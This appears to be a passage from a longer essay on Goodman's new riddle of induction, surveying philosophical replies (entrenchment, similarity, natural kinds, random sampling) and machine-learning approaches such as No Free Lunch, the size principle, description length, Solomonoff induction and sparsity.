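Someone who continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32 and someone who continues it with 31 both think they are giving more of the same, but they disagree about what "the same" is. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this problem affects every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, first in a 1946 article and then in the book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called it the new riddle of induction, to distinguish it from Hume's older question of why the past should be a guide to the future.

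### Grue and bleen

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, gives a simple inductive argument with a thousand premises: the first emerald is green, the second is green, and so on up to the thousandth. The conclusion is that all emeralds are green. The premises don't guarantee this, but most people would call the argument a good one. The obvious explanation is that every instance of a general claim gives it some support.

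Goodman's counterexample uses two invented words, *grue* and *bleen*, defined relative to a moment $t$, such as midnight tonight. Among the objects that someone examines before $t$, the green ones are *grue* and the blue ones are *bleen*. Among all other objects it is the other way round: the blue ones are *grue* and the green ones are *bleen*.

| Colour of the stone | Someone examines it before $t$ | Nobody examines it before $t$ |
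|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue, and it will still be both green and grue next year.

All thousand emeralds in the argument were green and were examined before $t$, so they were also grue. We can therefore replace "green" with "grue" throughout. The premises are still true and the argument has the same form, but it now concludes that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any emerald not examined before midnight is blue. The same thousand observations seem to support two incompatible predictions about an emerald dug up tomorrow.

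Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help, because if every emerald is grue, nature is uniform in that respect too. The choice of blue is arbitrary, since a similar word built from "green" and "purple" would make the same emeralds support a prediction of purple ones. In the terms used for neural networks, "green" and "grue" are rival definitions, and tomorrow's emerald is a separating input. The time of examination has the same role as the corner pixel in the photos of cats and dogs.

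### Does "grue" cheat by mentioning a time?

Nearly everyone's first reaction to "grue" is that it is an artificial word whose definition includes a date. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed restricting induction to purely qualitative predicates, which would exclude such words.

Goodman replied that the two vocabularies are symmetrical. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to learn "green" from a definition: an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is bleen and nobody does. The top row of the table shows that this definition is correct. For these speakers, "green" is defined in terms of a time and "grue" isn't, so whether a word looks artificial depends on which words a speaker starts with.

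There still seems to be a difference, because people can see that a stone is green without knowing the date. In 1968, Richard Swinburne used this difference to define a criterion. He called a predicate qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to an object without knowing how the object is related to any particular time, place or thing, and he gave qualitative predicates priority when predictions conflict. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that this rules out both too much and too little.

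Swinburne's rule excludes too much. "Born in France" isn't a qualitative predicate, because it names a particular place, yet we can sensibly use a random sample of a group's members to estimate how many of them were born there. That estimate will conflict with one based on a grue-like variant of "born in France". The variant isn't qualitative either, so the rule gives no way to choose between the two predicates.

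It rules out too little because one can build a bad predicate from good ones. Suppose someone describes each of the thousand emeralds in enough detail that no other stone fits the description. The predicate "exactly like emerald 1, or exactly like emerald 2, and so on up to emerald 1,000, or blue" mentions no date, and every emerald in the sample satisfies it. If we project it, we should expect all the other emeralds to be blue. The sequence rule that lists the shown terms and then gives something else is built the same way.

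*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes another popular strategy, which is to project only those properties that the observed things would have had even if nobody had observed them. An observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Thorn and Schurz think this is probably a necessary condition, but the long predicate meets it too, because emerald 1 would have fitted its own description even if nobody had observed it.

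Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, finds a difference between green and blue and grue and bleen in how they can be measured. Suppose someone measures an emerald's colour at almost exactly $t$, with a clock that may be a few seconds off. The result is a single region in terms of green and blue, a green stone at about time $t$, but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the moment was before $t$ and bleen if it was after. Scorzato argues that no single direct measurement has a split result like that, just as a single thermometer reading is never "either about 20 degrees or about 30". An instrument could report "grue" directly, but only by being less precise near $t$.

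This breaks the symmetry, because it depends on what instruments can do rather than on which words somebody learned first. But Scorzato admits that it isn't enough to solve the riddle, since one can still combine well-behaved measurements into a simple rule with a long list of exceptions. Excluding such rules requires a further principle about complexity.

### Projectibility and entrenchment

Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not. He explained the difference by past use. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it to make predictions, as they have with "green" but hardly ever with "grue". When two predictions fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman's rule favours the one whose predicate is much better entrenched.

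Goodman judged how entrenched a term is by its record of use in predictions, not by how familiar the word is. Philosophers have written "grue" many thousands of times without using it to predict that any emeralds will be blue. Goodman also let new terms inherit entrenchment from more general ones. Someone who opens a new bag of marbles can generalise about "marbles in this bag", although nobody has used that phrase before, because people have long generalised about bagfuls of things.

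Goodman would have rejected the objection that this only describes people's preference for "green" and doesn't justify it. He thought that people justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions people accept after reflection, adjusting each until the two agree. He believed that induction works the same way and has no deeper justification. He later wrote that a way of categorising things is right because it is entrenched.

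Scorzato defends a similar division between two problems. Asking for proof that a prediction will succeed returns us to Hume's problem. The new riddle is to state the assumptions behind the choices people already make. An answer must be a general rule, because a list of past choices doesn't help with the next one. Entrenchment does fairly well by this standard, since it is general and gives the accepted answer about emeralds.

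Entrenchment is much less helpful to someone who wants a reason to expect a green emerald tomorrow. Past successful predictions don't favour "green" over "grue", because whenever someone correctly predicted, before $t$, that the next emerald they examined would be green, a prediction of "grue" would also have been correct. The two words differ only in how often people have used them to make predictions. So entrenchment describes the preference accurately, but justifies it only for those who agree with Goodman that there is nothing further to ask for.

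The difficulty is greater for a learner that doesn't share our language. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent that sees objects as grue or bleen and has to work out which are green. They use this example against the philosopher Freitag, who held that projecting "grue" fails because we know the emeralds are grue only by knowing that someone examined them before $t$. The agent sees directly that the emeralds are grue and needs the date to work out that they are green, so Freitag's rule would have it project "grue". Thorn and Schurz regard this as an undesirable form of relativism.

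Entrenchment leads to the same result. If a society of such agents had made predictions about grue things for centuries, "grue" would be entrenched for them. Under Goodman's rule, they should expect blue emeralds tomorrow, and we should expect green ones. A learner with no history would have no entrenched predicates, so someone would have to give it a record of past predictions from elsewhere.

### Counting what things have in common

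It may seem simpler to group things by their similarity than by the words we use for them. A green emerald dug up tomorrow would be more similar to past emeralds than a blue one would. To use this as a rule, we need a way to measure similarity, and the simplest is to count the properties two things share.

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) presents a general theorem that covers both Goodman's grue emeralds and Watanabe's own ugly duckling theorem. According to the ugly duckling theorem, every pair of different things has the same number of properties in common, if every possible grouping of things counts as a property. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, which is why the theorem is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

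Suppose the world contains only three objects, swan $A$, swan $B$ and duckling $D$, and every set of these objects counts as a property. There are $2^3 = 8$ such sets, including the empty one. Two objects share a property when both belong to that set.

| Pair | Sets that contain both |
|---|---|
| Swan $A$ and swan $B$ | $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, B, D\}$ |
| Swan $A$ and duckling $D$ | $\{A, D\}$ and $\{A, B, D\}$ |
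| Swan $B$ and duckling $D$ | $\{B, D\}$ and $\{A, B, D\}$ |

Every pair shares exactly two properties. For $n$ objects, a set that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ objects, which gives

$$2^{n-2}$$

shared properties whichever pair we choose. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 sets. The reasoning resembles the count of functions that fit a set of training examples.

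A critic could object that an arbitrary set such as $\{A, D\}$ isn't a real property, so Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives a version that starts from predicates. Suppose the only basic features are whether a bird is white or grey and whether it is large or small. There are then four complete descriptions of a bird, and any predicate made from these features with "and", "or" and "not" amounts to a list of the descriptions it allows. That makes $2^4 = 16$ predicates, and any two birds with different descriptions share $2^2 = 4$ of them.

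A large white swan and a small white swan share four predicates: "white", "white or large", "white or small" and the trivial predicate that applies to every bird. A large white swan and a small grey duckling also share four: "white or small", "grey or large", the trivial predicate and "white if and only if large". The last has the same logical form as "grue" and the reversed-pixel rule, although it looks contrived.

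For illustration, Blumson measures the resemblance between two things as the number of properties they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. With 16 predicates, each pair shares four, and each member of the pair has four that the other lacks, so their resemblance is $4/12$, or one third. For any finite number of predicates, every pair of different things gets the same score.

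Blumson shows that it is hard to fix this by counting fewer properties. Leaving out the properties that nothing has doesn't help, because no pair shared them anyway, and every pair still scores one third. If we count only complete descriptions, every pair scores zero, because two different things never share one. The philosopher David Armstrong held an influential view between these extremes, which allows combinations with "and" but rejects negative and "either-or" properties. Blumson argues that on this view each thing has at most one property, so every pair of different things again scores zero.

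Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but give some more weight than others. If "white" has a weight of 5 and every other predicate has a weight of 1, the two swans share a total of 8, while the large swan and the duckling share 4. The swans now count as more similar, as we wanted, but only because we gave "white" more weight than "white if and only if large". Likewise, a measure of similarity that counts green emeralds as more alike than grue ones already gives "green" more weight than "grue".

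In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Goodman argued that the importance of each property also depends on the purpose of the comparison. In his example, a bystander at an airport may group luggage by shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares more about its weight, and the passengers about who owns it and where it is going. Saying that two bags are alike is almost uninformative unless we specify how they are alike.

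This conclusion is stronger than the example requires. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky developed a model of similarity in which shared and unshared features have weights that vary with the context. The model accounts for many of people's judgements of similarity, so similarity can be precise and useful once the context fixes the weights. But a model of how people weigh features doesn't show that their weights lead to true predictions.

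Even when everyone agrees on which respects of similarity matter, a group of things may not form a type just because every two of them are similar. Goodman describes three discs. The first is half red and half blue, the second is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

### Kinds in nature

Realists reply that some groupings are better than others because of how the world is, regardless of anyone's language or purposes. The American philosopher W. V. Quine defended a cautious version of this view in the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). Quine thought that predicates are projectible when they pick out kinds, which are groups of things that resemble one another, and applied this idea to a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green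 leaf is a non-black non-raven, yet nobody thinks we can learn about ravens by looking at leaves. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) explains Quine's answer, which was that the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible, and that non-ravens, unlike ravens, do not form a kind.

Quine agreed that nobody had managed to define similarity in simpler terms, and asked instead where people get their sense of it. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he called this sense one of our "animal endowments". Natural selection presumably produced it, to the extent that it leads to successful predictions, since animals that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones left fewer descendants. It changes as people grow up, and in the sciences theory eventually replaces it, which is why biologists group whales with mammals even though whales look like fish.

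Quine has to assume that the regularities that made our ancestors' groupings useful will continue. Natural selection can't supply this assumption. An ancestor who saw things as green and one who saw them as grue, with $t$ set at midnight tonight, would have picked the same berries every day so far and had the same number of children. Selection has the same limitation in Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model of evolution.

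The best reply on Quine's behalf is that a colour sense that switches at $t$ would need some kind of internal clock, and no ancestor gained anything from having one. This is biologically plausible, but it relies on knowledge of eyes and brains that people gained by induction, and on the idea that evolution doesn't produce useless mechanisms. Quine would not have minded, because he thought science could not be justified from outside science. For anyone who wants such a justification, his account explains why people prefer "green" but doesn't show that they are right to.

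*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* divides philosophical problems into those that successful AI has to solve and those that it has to evade, and puts the problem of natural kinds in the second group.

The American philosopher David Lewis defended a stronger realism in the 1980s. He accepted that every possible grouping of things has a corresponding property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. But he held that a small number of properties, such as the charges and masses of particles, are perfectly natural, and that physics aims to list them. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

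This gives Lewis an answer to Goodman's symmetry argument. Definitions should start from physics, not from the words a speaker happens to know, so it doesn't matter that "green" has a short definition in terms of "grue" and "bleen". In physical terms, "green" needs a long definition that mentions light, surfaces and perhaps eyes. "Grue" needs all of that, plus a similar definition of "blue" and a date.

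Lewis has to assume that some properties are objectively more natural than others and that our physics has found roughly the right ranking. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects that ordinary things don't usually resemble one another in their fundamental physical properties. Two emeralds look alike in colour and shape, not in the spin of their electrons. Degrees of naturalness are meant to connect ordinary properties to fundamental ones, but the definitions this requires are so long that nobody has written one out for "green", let alone compared it with another.

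It is even harder to say how anyone could know the ranking. A physicist could start from a grue-like property that is negative charge before $t$ and positive charge afterwards. Every experiment so far fits laws stated in those terms. Lewis may well be right that this property is not natural, but no observation made before $t$ shows it.

Realism also has to avoid circularity. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero defends the view that a kind's naturalness is simply its degree of projectibility, whereas most theories of natural kinds require more. The view has the advantage that people can judge a kind by how well it supports predictions. But if "natural" just means "projectible", saying that green things form a natural kind can't explain why "green" is projectible. A realist who wants an explanation has to say what else naturalness consists in, and why things that have it should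 go on behaving alike.

### Hume's problem or Goodman's?

Machine learning researchers usually trace the No Free Lunch theorems to Hume, as Wolpert himself has. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they restate Goodman's riddle instead.

The argument rests on how one proves the theorem. Take a learner that sorts things into two classes, and let $X$ be the set of training examples. For every concept $C$ that the learner might have to learn, there is a bent concept $C'$:

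$$C'(x) = \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } X \\ 1 - C(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$C'$ agrees with $C$ on every training example and disagrees with it everywhere else. The training labels are the same under both concepts, so the learner gives the same answers whichever concept is true. If it classifies 90% of new inputs correctly when the true concept is $C$, it classifies 10% correctly when the true concept is $C'$. The average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Every concept has such a partner (in Lauc's words, for every "green" concept there is a "grue" concept), so the average over all concepts is also 50%.

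Lauc adds that the theorem implies too much can be learned from the data, rather than nothing, since the same data support every possible continuation. Goodman made the same complaint about induction, but he gave a single example, while the theorem covers all concepts. Lauc removes this difference by restating Goodman's riddle to cover all languages. In the restated version, any method of induction projects predicates with an average success of 50% across all possible languages.

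The result in the restated riddle holds only if the range of languages is unrestricted, or at least closed under permutation. A collection is closed under permutation if shuffling the inputs of any concept in it always gives another concept in it. Lauc notes that only a tiny fraction of collections have this property. So almost any restriction on the languages a learner may use gives some methods an advantage over others, though the theorem doesn't determine which restriction to choose.

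Lauc is right about the construction, since $C'$ is a mathematical version of "grue". The claim that the theorems don't restate Hume's problem is less convincing, because they use Goodman's construction to reach a conclusion much closer to Hume's. Goodman never doubted that people should expect emeralds to be green. He wanted to know what distinguishes that expectation from the expectation that they are grue. The theorems also give $C$ and $C'$ equal weight, and it follows that no method beats guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weights assume learning is impossible, which Hume said nobody could rule out.

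Lauc also compares the lessons people draw from the two results. Goodman's readers conclude that nobody can investigate the world without bringing a language to it, and machine learning researchers conclude that there is no learning without bias. These lessons are nearly the same, because a set of basic predicates can be an inductive bias. Lauc wonders whether someone could turn entrenchment into a formal restriction on what a learner considers. That would give the learner a bias taken from the history of human classification, and the merits of the bias would depend on that history.

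### An answer from random sampling

Scorzato reports that, seventy years after Goodman's book, no solution to the problem it posed is widely accepted, and that many philosophers doubt there is one. In a recent attempt, Thorn and Schurz ask which predicates lead to reliable predictions when conditions for induction are ideal, rather than trying to define good predicates.

They set two conditions. The sample must be random, so that every group of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn. The domain must also be stable, which means that the objects' properties don't depend on which objects are sampled. If examining a stone turned it green, even a random sample would be misleading about the stones left behind.

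A small example shows how these conditions separate "green" from "grue". Suppose a box holds twenty emeralds. Someone draws ten at random before $t$ and finds that all ten are green, and nobody looks at the others before $t$. If all twenty are grue, the ten left in the box are blue. By the stability condition, the stones had their colours before the draw, so the box held ten green stones and ten blue ones, and the draw picked exactly the green ones. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten stones from twenty, so the chance of this is 1 in 184,756. If all twenty are green, any draw would produce ten green stones.

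Projecting "grue" from a sample is unreliable. If all twenty emeralds are green, then whichever ten someone draws, those ten are grue and the other ten are bleen. The estimate from the sample would be 100% grue, but the true figure is 50%.

The approach allows people to project many gerrymandered properties, as long as membership in the sample doesn't affect which objects have them. Thorn and Schurz still think natural properties are useful, because they support more reliable predictions when the sample is small. Naturalness then matters by degree and isn't needed to exclude "grue".

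Someone who grew up with "grue" could repeat the symmetry argument against the stability condition. The condition is about intrinsic properties, which don't depend on a thing's relations to other things. We say that being green is intrinsic and being grue is not, because whether a stone is grue depends on whether someone examined it. The grue speaker says the opposite. So Thorn and Schurz must assume there is a fact about which properties are intrinsic. This is a realist assumption, but a weaker one than Lewis's ranking of all properties.

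The other condition causes more trouble in practice. Thorn and Schurz say that people may dismiss predictions about grue things to the extent that they can reasonably take their own situation to be close to ideal. The box of emeralds is close to ideal. But Goodman asked about emeralds that stay underground until after $t$, and those never had a chance of being in the sample. To treat the sample as if it were random, one has to believe that an emerald's colour is unrelated to when a miner finds it. Everyone believes this because of what they know about minerals, but that knowledge came from induction too. Like the emeralds still underground, a photo with a yellow corner pixel had no chance of being in the sample, which in the network's case is its training photos.

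## Simplicity, sparsity and other ways to choose between definitions

We can write a procedure that selects "green" over "grue" without settling why "green" is the better word. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several such procedures, and most have theorems about how well the selected definition will perform. Every one of these theorems depends on something the examples don't supply, such as a list of candidate rules, a language to write them in or a set of features.

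### The number game and the size principle

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, describes a game in which a short computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few random examples of the accepted numbers. Eight players saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. Their ratings were near 1 for powers of two and near 0 for everything else, although "even numbers" fits the examples just as well.

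Tenenbaum explains this by the size principle. If the program accepts $|h|$ numbers and someone draws the examples from them at random, each example has probability $1/|h|$. The probability of a set $X$ of $n$ examples is therefore

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

if $h$ contains all of them, and zero otherwise. There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. The four examples favour the powers of two by

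$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800.$$

If the program accepted every even number, four random draws would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

A single example provides much weaker evidence. After 16 alone, the ratio is only 50 to 6, and "powers of four", which has three members, has twice the likelihood of "powers of two". Tenenbaum's model averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its likelihood and its prior probability (its probability before any examples), so its predictions are hedged after one example and can be nearly all-or-nothing after four. People's ratings changed in the same way. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in them, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest set that fits.

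But consider "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which Tenenbaum mentions as logically possible and psychologically implausible. It contains only the four numbers the players saw, so the size principle prefers it to the natural rule by

$$\left(\frac{6}{4}\right)^4 \approx 5.$$

Only the prior can exclude the rule that rejects 4 and 32. A prior that favours the natural rule by a hundred to one would be enough for now, but more draws could outweigh it. If twenty random draws produced neither 4 nor 32, the likelihood ratio would be about 3,300 in favour of the rule that rejects them, and it would be sensible to suspect that the program follows that rule.

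In Tenenbaum's model the rule with exceptions has zero prior probability, because it isn't one of the 5,083 hypotheses. These are familiar mathematical properties, such as being prime or a multiple of a small number, and intervals of consecutive numbers. Tenenbaum chose these two kinds of hypothesis because earlier studies had found them in people's judgements of which digits are similar. That makes the model a good account of how people generalise, but it takes as given their sense of which numbers form a natural group.

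The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the category. Engineers more often collect photos first and label them afterwards. The labels are then equally probable under every definition that fits them, so the size of the category doesn't affect the comparison. If the engineers had instead drawn their cat photos at random from everything the definition of "cat" covers, a thousand photos with red corner pixels would be strong evidence that it covers only cats with red corners. In either case, the principle wouldn't help rule out the reversed-pixel rule. That rule covers cats with red corners and dogs without them, and there could easily be as many of those photos as there are photos of cats.

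### The shortest description

A more general approach replaces the list of hypotheses with a charge for length. A description language gives each rule $f$ a length $\ell(f)$ in bits, subject to the condition

$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \leq 1.$$

It follows that at most $2^k$ rules have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, so short descriptions are scarce. The minimum description length principle is to choose the shortest rule that fits all the examples. (The C-test's unquestionable items rely on a similar preference, with a safety margin.)

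Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the standard guarantee. Suppose the true rule is $f^*$ and the $n$ training inputs come independently from one source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule's error rate on further inputs from that source is at most

$$\frac{\ell(f^*)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a true rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 0.7%. A rule that errs on a fraction $p$ of inputs fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n$. A bad rule is therefore very unlikely to fit them all, and there are too few short rules for any bad one among them to be likely to do so. Making a set of equally long candidate rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to each description, because $2^{20}$ is about a million.

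The guarantee holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, including one in which the reversed-pixel rule is shorter than the intended one, because the two rules never disagree on photos from the training source. So the theorem shows that committing in advance to a small number of candidates helps, but not that simple rules are more likely to be true. Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that theorems of this kind don't support Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

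### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every program that reproduces the data, instead of only the shortest, and giving short programs more weight. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual formula. Let $U$ be a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and let $|p|$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. The probability of a string of data $x$ is

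$$P(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers all programs whose output on $U$ begins with $x$. The probability that the symbol $a$ comes next is $P(xa)/P(x)$. Each weight is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit.

Suppose only two programs reproduce the data. One is 10 bits long and continues the data with 0, and the other is 13 bits long and continues it with 1. The shorter program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the predicted probability of 0 is 8/9.

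Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for this method as a general theory of inductive reasoning. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the data come from a probability distribution that a computer could calculate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this condition is still an assumption about the world, and is hard to evaluate.

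The choice of $U$ causes more trouble for anyone with a limited amount of data. The limit on how much a change of language can alter a sequence's complexity applies here too. If $K_U(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ on computer $U$, then for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

for every $x$. This is the invariance theorem, and people often cite it to show that the choice of computer hardly matters. Sterkenburg explains why that depends on what one holds fixed. If we fix the two computers and collect more and more data, the difference in length per symbol shrinks to nothing. If we fix the data and vary the computers, the difference can be as large as we like, and so can the ratio between the probabilities that they assign to those data.

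For example, suppose that on some computer the program for "all emeralds are grue" takes 3 bits and the program for "all emeralds are green" takes 20. Both reproduce every observation before $t$. If these were the only two programs, Solomonoff induction would give odds of $2^{17}$ to 1, or about 131,000 to 1, that the first emerald examined after $t$ is blue. When it turns out to be green, the grue program is ruled out, and every later prediction is right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of universal computer. It does so here too, but only after a wrong prediction about the first emerald after $t$, which is the one we wanted to know about.

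Another difficulty is that no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg traces this to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. It calculates the predictor's output for the next binary digit, writes down a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than 50%, and repeats. A method that learns every computable pattern therefore can't be computable.

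Defenders reply that real methods can approximate the ideal. Sven Neth found a dilemma in this reply, and Sterkenburg agrees with Neth. Two computable approximations may not converge on the same predictions, even when the data come from a computable source. So a defender who answers the objection about computability by pointing to approximations can't also answer the objection about the choice of computer by pointing to eventual agreement.

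Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the ideal method works. One can define exactly the same predictors without mentioning program length, as weighted averages over a class of hypotheses. The proof of convergence requires every hypothesis in the class to have some positive weight, but it doesn't depend on which hypotheses have more.

### Accessibility from an information vantage point

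Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction but accept much of the complaint about language. They cite Neth, Herrmann, Sterkenburg and Simon McGregor as critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard". They observe that any probability distribution counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, which makes simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

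They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, measured by how short an instruction can reach something from the information one already has. They call that information a vantage point. The length of the instruction depends on the recipient's vantage point. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out in full, by giving a compressed file to someone with the software to open it, by giving a short download command to someone with an internet connection, or by saying "text of Hamlet" to someone who has memorised the play.

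Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer $U$ with access to an endless tape of background information $q$, such as a copy of the World Wide Web. The predictor $M^q$ is Solomonoff's method on this computer, so a program that can look something up in $q$ doesn't have to contain it. This makes the program shorter only if the directions for finding the text are shorter than the text itself. The Library of Babel, in Jorge Luis Borges's story, contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to any one book would generally be as long as the book, so having the whole library in $q$ would generally not help.

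Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with any other predictor. A predictor's loss on data $x$ is the sum of $\log_2(1/\text{probability})$ over the outcomes that occur, which is also how C-test ONE prices a phrase. If another predictor has code $p$, then

$$\text{loss}(M^q) - \text{loss}(p) \leq I^q(p : x) + c.$$

Here $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits by which access to $p$ shortens the description of $x$ when $q is already available, and $c$ depends only on $U$. So a predictor can beat $M^q$ by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that isn't in $q$, as a betting program would if next year's results were written into it. A second theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to generate such information, even with random numbers.

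This gives a reason to treat $f_1(x) = x$ differently from the cubic $f_2$ that agrees with it at 4, 8 and 11. Anyone could write a program that selects $f_1$ from the single example $f(4) = 4$, but a program that selects $f_2$ from that example would need to contain the equivalent of the other two.

Ebtekar and colleagues guarantee only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$. They say they can't be sure that $M^q$ itself will predict well. They also acknowledge that the method remains incomputable, and that any predictor a computer can run may do worse, by an unlimited margin, than another that confidently predicts the opposite.

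Accessibility also doesn't give everyone the same definition. Our libraries contain a lot about green things, so "green" is easy for us to reach. A society of Goodman's grue speakers would have libraries that made "grue" easier to reach, and the theorem would hold for them as well. In this respect the proposal resembles Goodman's entrenchment, but it uses all available information instead of a record of predictions. It improves on entrenchment by explaining why a learner might be content with the definition it can reach, since the learner couldn't have used the others.

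### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues use a narrower notion of simplicity and get a guarantee that survives a distribution shift. A rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the input's $n$ features. Suppose the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse, and a learner finds some $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits every training example. The number of examples it needs is, up to a constant factor,

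$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules available on $k$ features, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. With this many examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such $h$ has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training source. The same bound holds on any other source where the features used by $f$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution as in training, however the other features change.

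The term $k\log n$ comes from not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, so with $k = 10$ the term is about 80, using natural logarithms. Doubling $n$ adds only about 7.

Their version of Goodman's riddle has two features: the time $t$, and $e$, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule has to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" outputs $e$. The grue rule outputs $e$ before some time $T$ and $1-e$ from then on, so it depends on both features. A learner restricted to one feature can't adopt the grue rule, and adopts $e$ instead. Because $e$ doesn't depend on the time, the guarantee covers later stones, as long as emeralds and sapphires turn up in the same proportions as before.

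Training and test data have to match even on features that only the learned rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues show why with a two-feature version of the red-pixel case. The true rule is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example and 1 in every test example. The rule $h(x) = x_1 \oplus x_2$ then fits the training examples perfectly and is wrong on every test example, even if $x_1$ has the same distribution in both sets.

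Under the theorem, a learner that may use two features can still arrive at $h$. The guarantee doesn't cover $h$, because $x_2$ has changed, but it still covers a learner that chose $x_1$ from the same data. This has some practical use, since an engineer can find out which features a learned rule uses and check whether they have shifted, although it is harder to find out which features the true rule uses.

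The training and test sources don't have to match exactly. If every event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in the test source has at least a tenth of that probability in training, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples as it would with an exact match. But if $x_2$ never varied in training, no number of examples is enough.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which Californians earn over $50,000 a year and tested it on Texans. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many of the 711 available columns it used. On Californians left out of the training data, accuracy rose to nearly 88% and stayed there as the model used more columns. On Texans, it peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. They present this as an association between sparsity and robustness, not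 as a test of their theorem, because they compared the two states one column at a time and didn't know which columns the true rule would use.

Whether a rule is sparse depends on what counts as a feature. Let $g$ be a feature equal to $e$ before $T$ and to $1-e$ afterwards. For someone who starts from $t$ and $g$, the grue rule is just $g$, while the green rule needs both features. This is another form of Goodman's symmetry reply. Aaronson and colleagues answer it by assuming that we always perceive the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. That is reasonable for a camera, which records pixels rather than mixtures of pixels and dates, but pixels aren't the features the example needs. Telling a cat from a dog takes a large share of the pixels in a photo, so the intended rule isn't sparse in terms of pixels, and the reversed rule needs at most one more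 pixel.

They offer a second version for cases where the choice of features is arbitrary. The first layer of a neural network typically replaces its inputs with weighted sums of them, which can turn a rule about one number into a rule about many. In the second version, a rule may depend on $k$ weighted sums of the features instead of $k$ features. Rotating the coordinates then no longer affects which rules count as simple, and a similar guarantee holds if the relevant sums have the same joint distribution in training and testing. However, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$. The rules applied to the sums also need some restriction, or the VC dimension may be infinite.

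This deals with rotations but not with grue. The feature $g$ isn't a weighted sum of $t$ and $e$, so a person who starts from $g$ still has a different list of simple rules. The second version also allows $x_1 \oplus x_2$, a rule that the first could exclude. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ equals 1 exactly when $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so it depends on a single weighted sum, just as $x_1$ does. Allowing only rules that test whether a sum exceeds some threshold would still exclude it, but then the choice depends on that restriction, which someone has to justify.

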